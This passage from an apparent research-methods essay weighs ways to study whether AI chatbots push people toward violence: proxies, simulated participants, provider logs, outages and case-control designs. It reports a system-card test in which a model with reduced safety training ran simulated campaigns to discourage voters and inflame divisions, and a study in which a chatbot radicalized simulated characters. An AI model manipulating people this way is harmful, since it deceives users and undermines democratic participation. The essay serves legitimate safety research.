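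A study can't feasibly use violence itself as the outcome, because it would need 7.8 million people in each arm, as the last row of the table shows. It would also be unethical. If the effect were real, about 78 people in the neutral arm and 117 in the exposed arm would commit violence, so the study would have caused about 39 people to become violent. Every feasible study therefore has to measure a substitute for violence, and the study's value depends on how closely that substitute tracks violence.

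### Milder beliefs

One substitute is a less dangerous belief that often accompanies extremism, such as the belief that a hidden group controls the government. Researchers can strengthen such a belief slightly and then correct it, as they did in the AI experiments on conspiracy theories.

Measuring a milder belief is only useful if changing that belief also changes support for violence, and a correlation does not establish that. Radical attitudes and radical intentions correlate at 0.48. If attitudes caused all of that correlation, a text that raised attitudes by 0.20 standard deviations would raise intentions by about 0.10 standard deviations. If a third factor, such as anger, caused both, the same text might leave intentions unchanged. The AI conversations after Charlie Kirk's assassination, for instance, changed beliefs about the killing but not support for political violence, which was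 already very low.

Researchers should measure violent intention alongside a milder belief, even when they try to change only the milder belief. If the two repeatedly moved together in small, reversible trials, the milder belief would become a more credible stand-in for violent intention.

### Former extremists and practitioners as judges

People who have left a movement, and the social workers and police officers who deal with its members, can help researchers choose realistic material and write a study's questions. They know things that graders of AI output usually don't. A former neo-Nazi might notice that a text uses the right slogans in a way no member would, or that a chatbot's sympathetic reply sounds like the recruiter who once befriended him.

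Former extremists' predictions about the effects of extremist content need testing. According to METR, the result of the biology trial surprised most of the subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Former extremists also know mainly what worked on themselves, as they remember it years later. Researchers could ask them to predict the results of persuasion trials on harmless subjects and check their answers. If a judge could not tell which of two articles about housing had persuaded more people, researchers would have little reason to trust that judge's predictions about manifestos.

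### Simulated people

A language model can play the person being persuaded, which puts nobody at risk and costs very little. Seckin and colleagues had one copy of a small Meta model play 3,309 characters, each with the traits of a real respondent to an American survey. A second copy talked with each character for 30 turns and tried to make one of the character's beliefs more extreme. The belief was important to the character in some conversations and trivial in others. In the control conversations, the second copy discussed the same belief neutrally.

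The characters became more extreme on all six measures, including support for violent protest and willingness to go to war. Reinforcing an important belief had a larger effect than promoting a trivial one. These results are weak evidence that chatbots radicalize people by agreeing with them, because the beliefs were hardly political. One of the important ones was that spending time outdoors improves well-being, and few real people would become more willing to go to war because a chatbot kept agreeing with them about that.

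Some answers also depended on features of the model. Rewording the question about war changed the results. A few characters confused supporters of a belief with its opponents, and others refused to answer, saying they were an AI and had no feelings. Seckin and colleagues say that AI agents are not models of humans and that their study is about the agents' own vulnerability. The most similar experiment with real participants found no such strengthening of existing views.

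Anthropic ran into the same limit when it tested whether a model could manipulate people. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a version with reduced safety training that ran two simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage voters and one to inflame social divisions. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, respectively, high enough to meet the higher of the company's two thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company still called the result inconclusive. The scores were near the test's maximum, and Claude had played the users. Measuring whether someone comes to trust a model, or keeps a new belief afterward, requires human participants.

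Researchers can still use simulations to prepare a study, for example to find confusing questions or to narrow a thousand possible prompts down to twenty before involving any participants. They could also check whether simulated people reproduce the results of human trials on harmless topics such as housing policy. But a match there would be weak evidence that simulations are accurate for the rare person close to violence, whom survey data hardly describe.

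### Provider logs

AI companies have records of real conversations, including some with people whom researchers could not ethically expose to extremist material. With proper privacy protection, outside researchers could use these records to track the language of users for a few months after they express support for violence. The researchers could see whether the user or the chatbot mentioned violence first, and whether the user's language changed before or after the chatbot agreed with the user.

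Chat logs record what people write, and very few violent statements lead to violence. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are seriously moving toward an attack. Software that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would flag 900 real cases and about 100,000 false ones. More than 99 percent of the flagged users would be harmless, so a change in the number of flags would mostly reflect changes in how harmless users talk. People who switch to another chatbot, or to a model on their own computer, also stop appearing in the logs.

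A company could learn more by varying its own safeguards at random. Of the conversations in which a user starts to justify violence, for instance, half could get the usual careful reply and half a reply that asks more questions about the user's reasons. The company could then compare later messages to see which reply worked better. Both groups would get a reply that the company considers safe, so the experiment would withhold nothing from anyone. It would measure the effect of a design choice rather than of having a chatbot at all.

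### Staggered releases and outages

When a chatbot becomes available in some countries before others, or stops working for a day, researchers can compare places or times with and without it. Studies of radio and Facebook used this method, but it is harder to apply to chatbots because users can switch to a competitor within a minute. Researchers can also learn little from an outage of a few hours about a relationship that has lasted for months.

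Terrorism is also too rare for this method to detect a modest effect. The European Union had 45 attacks last year. If attacks were independent, it would take about 37 years of data with chatbots and 37 without them to detect a 10 percent increase reliably. For attacks on refugees in Germany, at nearly 1,700 a year, it would take about one year of each. Both cases would actually require more data because attacks come in clusters. Staggered releases are therefore more promising for studying hate crime or traffic to extremist forums than terrorism.

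Researchers can also create the equivalent of an outage by paying people to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after they went back to using AI.

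That trial did not measure extremism, and most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. But the approach suits research on extremism because participants don't have to see propaganda. If chatbots replace friends who might object to violent ideas, people who stop using chatbots should show some change in whom they talk to and perhaps in what they believe. A similar trial among heavy users of companion apps would be more informative, but the researchers would need to watch for distress in people who lost a companion they relied on.

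### Offender files with a comparison group

For an outcome this rare, it is more efficient to start with people who have already offended and look back. Epidemiologists study rare diseases this way, using case-control studies. They take people with the disease and similar people without it, and compare how many in each group had some earlier exposure.

Suppose 10 percent of all young men, and 18 percent of young men arrested for terrorism, had discussed a political grievance with a chatbot at length before showing any sign of violent intent. The odds of having had such a discussion would then be twice as high among those arrested. By the same formula as before, a study could detect that difference with about 290 offenders and 290 other people. EU police arrested 486 terrorism suspects last year, so a few governments working together could find enough offenders.

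How researchers code each case matters more than how many cases they count. A category such as "used ChatGPT" would be useless because so many people use it. For each offender, researchers would record which AI tool he used and when, and whether he used it for propaganda, conversation or planning. They would also record whether the offender or the AI raised violence first, and whether the evidence came from a chat log or only from a police statement.

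Earlier studies of online radicalization lacked a comparison group. Researchers could use people arrested for other offenses whose phones the police have also examined, or they could compare violent with nonviolent extremists. *The Role of the Internet and Social Media on Radicalization* (Aryaeinejad and Scherer, 2024) describes a precedent funded by the US Justice Department. A University of Maryland team collected social media data on people who had committed violent and nonviolent hate crimes or other ideologically motivated offenses to compare how they had radicalized.

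Even a well-matched study would not prove that chatbots caused the violence. Men already drawn to violence may be more likely to bring their grievances to a chatbot, and researchers will often have to guess when a man first showed violent intent. Finding no difference between the groups would still be evidence against a large effect. Current lists of plots involving AI cannot provide such evidence because they include only people who used AI.

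### Ethical limits

Seckin and colleagues give two reasons for studying AI agents instead of people. They say that radicalization studies on humans would raise serious ethical problems, and that asking people about their radicalization during a conversation would influence the rest of it, making the experiment impossible to interpret. The second problem seems avoidable if researchers randomly assign people to conversations of different lengths and question each person only at the end.

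The ethical problem is harder, but its size depends on the study's design. In the worked example, a lasting shift of 0.08 standard deviations moved about 305 people in a million over the threshold for violent intent. On the same assumptions, a trial that exposed 9,800 people to extremist material would move about three of them over it, and the expected number of attackers would be 0.003. A trial with 39,200 people in each of four exposed arms would move about 48 people over the threshold in total. Debriefing should lower these numbers, but a more precise estimate still requires exposing more people. A study designed to detect a tiny advantage for AI text would be hard to justify unless the result would change what companies or governments do.

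Debriefing also makes it harder to measure lasting effects. If researchers correct the material immediately, a survey a month later measures the combined effect of the exposure and the correction. If they wait a month, they leave participants with an unanswered case for violence in the meantime. For extremist material, the safer choice is to correct it the same day and use the later survey to check that no harm remains. Researchers can measure how long AI persuasion lasts in separate trials, on topics where a lasting change of mind would be harmless.

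An ethics committee would probably require researchers to exclude children, people in a mental health crisis and anyone who already justifies violence. Officials worry most about these groups, and media exposure had a larger effect on people high in aggression. A trial of stable adults would therefore probably underestimate the danger to the most susceptible people. It would be wrong to solve this by experimenting on people without their knowledge, as in the covert study of AI accounts on a public forum, because researchers cannot exclude, monitor or debrief people who do not know they are taking part.

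Researchers can ethically involve people at higher risk when the aim is to help them. In one project that Aryaeinejad and Scherer list, a team at the University of Massachusetts Lowell used a randomized trial to evaluate Operation250, a program that teaches internet safety to prevent terrorism. A similar trial could test whether a chatbot that challenges violent ideas makes people less willing to use violence, with trained staff ready to step in. It would measure a change in people at higher risk, who matter most, and participants would have a reasonable chance of benefiting. It would not show how much more willing to use violence a different chatbot could make the same people, because weakening a belief and strengthening it may not be equally easy.
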